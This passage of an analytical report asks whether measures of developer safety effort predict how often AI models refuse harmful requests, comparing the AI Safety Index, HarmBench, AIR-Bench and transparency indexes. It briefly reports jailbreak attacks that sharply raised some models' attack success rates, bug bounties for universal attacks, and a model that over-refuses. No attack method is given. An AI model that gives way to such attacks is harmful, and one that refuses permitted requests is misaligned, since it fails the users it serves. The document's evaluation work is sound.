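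A total count of safety staff would also combine very different jobs. Z.ai's team works on immediate product safety, including filters and resistance to attack. OpenAI's list includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. That work may matter a great deal for future systems, but it doesn't necessarily stop a current model from answering a harmful request. Basic refusal training takes few resources, so ten people may be enough to do it well. Staff numbers might therefore predict resistance to skilled attackers better than they predict refusals of plain requests.

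The survey question about safety teams doesn't cover money or computing power. The index does report that OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. This amount is a measure of effort, but the fund supports research on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, not on refusing harmful requests. Revenue and market value are easier to find, but they measure only a company's resources.

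### Published research

The institute also tracks the safety research that companies publish, using an outside list from September 2025 and adding later papers. A publication count depends on both how much safety work a developer does and how much it discloses, so a developer that carefully trains its models to refuse harmful requests but publishes nothing about it gets no credit for that work.

If one developer publishes a better way to train refusals, its competitors can also use the method and may make their models more harmless without doing any research themselves. This would weaken the correlation between a developer's research and its models' harmlessness, even if the research were very effective.

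Research is one of four indicators in the index's existential safety domain, which covers preparation for extreme risks. Anthropic and OpenAI got D+ in this domain, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six companies failed. Alibaba was one of those six, but its Qwen3.6 Max had the highest average of the eight models with results on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University. A company's research on extreme risks seems to be a poor guide to how often its current models refuse.

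### Testing before release

Developers often describe their testing in system cards, but these descriptions measure only the effort that a company chooses to report. In the institute's survey, two companies said that an outside evaluator had continuous access to a model for more than two weeks before release. The length of access doesn't measure hours of testing, because two weeks could include one afternoon of automated tests or daily work by a team of ten.

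Much of this testing has little to do with refusals. The index's risk assessment domain concentrates on what a model is capable of, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators often test a version without refusal training, because refusals would hide the model's abilities. The results may lead a company to add safeguards, but a model could go through hundreds of hours of these tests and still answer harmful requests.

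Bug bounties, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, are sometimes more relevant. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new attack that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first such attack on GPT-5.5 to succeed on all five of its biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for a broader range of security and abuse problems. xAI's programme excludes the model's behaviour, and the institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

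The maximum prize for breaking a model doesn't show how much its developer spends, because the developer pays only when someone succeeds. The developer of a weak model may pay many people, so total payments would partly measure how easy the model is to break, and the weakest models could appear to have received the most effort.

### Harmlessness scores inside the AI Safety Index

Seven experts graded the companies in six domains, and the overall score is the average. One domain, Current Harms, includes results from HELM Safety and from AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies prohibit. A correlation between the overall score and harmlessness is therefore partly automatic, because the score includes measures of harmlessness. The index also contains the same circular inference as Li and colleagues' paper, since it treats strong results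 on TrustLLM, another benchmark in the domain, as a sign that companies have invested in making their models harmless.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Multiplying a company's overall score by six, subtracting its Current Harms grade and dividing by five gives the average of the other five domains. Each letter grade covers a range of scores, so the third column of the table is approximate. The table omits Meta because the index has no benchmark results for Meta's current model, Muse Spark.

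| Developer and model tested | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Without Current Harms | HarmBench | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | 2.6 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.87 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
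| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.47 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Across these eight companies, the overall score correlates at 0.62 with HarmBench and 0.48 with AIR-Bench. Without the Current Harms domain, the correlations are about 0.59 and 0.43. The overlap inflates the relationship only slightly because this domain makes up just a sixth of the score. Google's AIR-Bench figure may be a few points too low, since it is below all four category scores it should summarise, but correcting it would change little.

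This comparison comes closer than most to testing the effort explanation, and the correlation of 0.59 is in the direction that explanation predicts. But with eight companies, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. The panel also had the benchmark results when it graded the other domains, so a model's poor results may have lowered its developer's grades for policies and governance too.

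The other five domains measure a mixture of effort and disclosure, and much of what they cover is unrelated to refusals. Companies gain credit for protecting whistleblowers, supporting a public statement against building superintelligence, and answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey. xAI didn't answer the survey this time, which could explain part of the fall in its overall grade from D to F. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about its practices.

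### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes several leading developers, scored in the middle. The index gives points for publishing information, not for harmless answers, so companies with higher scores do not necessarily have more harmless models.

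A measure of safety effort based on disclosure would be hard to interpret, because disclosure depends on a company's customers. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest, averaging about five times as many points for information on how they build their models. Business customers may demand documents that ordinary users never ask for, and that demand has little to do with how often a model refuses.

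A low score also doesn't show whether a developer takes no steps to reduce its models' risks or takes some and doesn't describe them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes, for example, that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them.

How the researchers gathered the information could matter too. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that seven companies, including IBM and OpenAI, submitted their own reports. The index team had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The models the team scored, such as Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, are also older than those in the institute's 2026 index.

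### When size and wealth point in different directions

Because these measures of effort are so weak, the most useful evidence comes from models whose size and developer would lead to different predictions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is a small model from a rich company, and it was the safest of the 32 open models in Li and colleagues' ranking. Google's Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters did better than Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 235 billion, although Google released them first. These cases count against the idea that a model has to be very large to be harmless, but not against the idea that it needs a rich developer.

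Mistral's Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, also did better than Alibaba's Qwen3, with 235 billion. Mistral is much poorer than Alibaba, so neither size nor wealth predicts this result. But Ministral 3 came out eight months later, and general progress in safety training may have helped.

Mistral Large 3 is a very large model with weak safeguards. It is about as large as DeepSeek V3.2, but it refused only 40 per cent of the prohibited requests in AIR-Bench, so size is not enough to make a model harmless. A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the low rate. Mistral has less money than its American rivals, but basic refusal training costs little.

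The clearest evidence against using a developer's wealth to predict its models' safety comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Its 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS model was among the most vulnerable in Li and colleagues' ranking, and more vulnerable than the much smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B. One attack raised its attack success rate from 0.6 to 96.5 per cent. ByteDance could have afforded more safety work, but how much it did on this model is unknown, and inferring that from the score would be circular.

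Li and colleagues also tested closed models with the same type of attack. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the attack raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.5 to 75.8 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, an older model from OpenAI's small tier, the share was 1.7 per cent without the attack and 1.2 per cent with it. One would not expect this difference from the models' sizes or their developers' wealth. Part of it may come from the services rather than the models, because companies differ in how much control they give users over how a conversation is set up.

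xAI is a harder case. The Future of Life Institute's panel failed it and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, yet Grok 4.3 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on AIR-Bench and slightly beat it on HarmBench. Either a company can produce a fairly harmless model with little safety work, or xAI does work that it doesn't disclose. The company's F for Current Harms had more to do with its products in use. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors, which tests of written refusals don't measure.

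DeepSeek's position depends on the test. Its HarmBench score of 0.68 is well below Google's 0.87, but the two companies are almost level on AIR-Bench. DeepSeek also has a lower average on HELM Safety, at 0.80 against 0.87, but its average includes a score of 0.49 on a test of social bias, while Google's leaves out a score of 0.00 on the same test. Google's zero is probably a technical failure, since guessing would score about a third. Without the bias test, DeepSeek averages 0.89 and Google 0.87. DeepSeek therefore provides only weak evidence about developers whose models do badly.

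### Refusing less on purpose

A developer with plenty of money and skill may still want its model to refuse less. The AI Safety Index includes a set of difficult virology questions that experts judged too hazardous to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse about 42 per cent of them, Grok 4.3 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 84 per cent, while the other five models failed to refuse at least 98 per cent. (The index calls these figures refusal rates, but it counts lower numbers as better, so they must be the share that the models did not refuse.)

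GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 on HarmBench, so OpenAI knows how to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The gap between its model and Anthropic's on the virology questions may therefore come from different policies on research with both helpful and harmful uses, and it is weak evidence of either company's safety budget.

The law can also influence which requests a developer's models refuse. Chinese regulations set requirements for refusals and for security assessments before release, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. This may help explain why Alibaba's and Z.ai's models refused so many AIR-Bench requests even though neither company has published a safety framework. But DeepSeek's model refused less often under the same laws. Z.ai's model may also be overcautious. It refused the most AIR-Bench requests but had the lowest score on XSTest, which penalises over-refusal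 (0.46, compared with 0.75 for the next lowest).

The pattern of failures can help distinguish a permissive policy from weak safeguards. If a company wants its model to answer a type of request, the model should answer it when someone asks plainly. Seed-OSS refused nearly all plain requests and failed only under attack, so policy can't explain its poor result. For Mistral Large 3, policy may explain part of the HarmBench score of 0.47. Policy less convincingly explains the model's 0.91 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clearly dangerous requests on which Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba all scored 1.00.

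Researchers could distinguish safeguard failures from policy choices more reliably by testing each model against its own developer's rules and counting only the answers that those rules forbid as failures. This requires a published description of how the model should behave, and of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI provide one.
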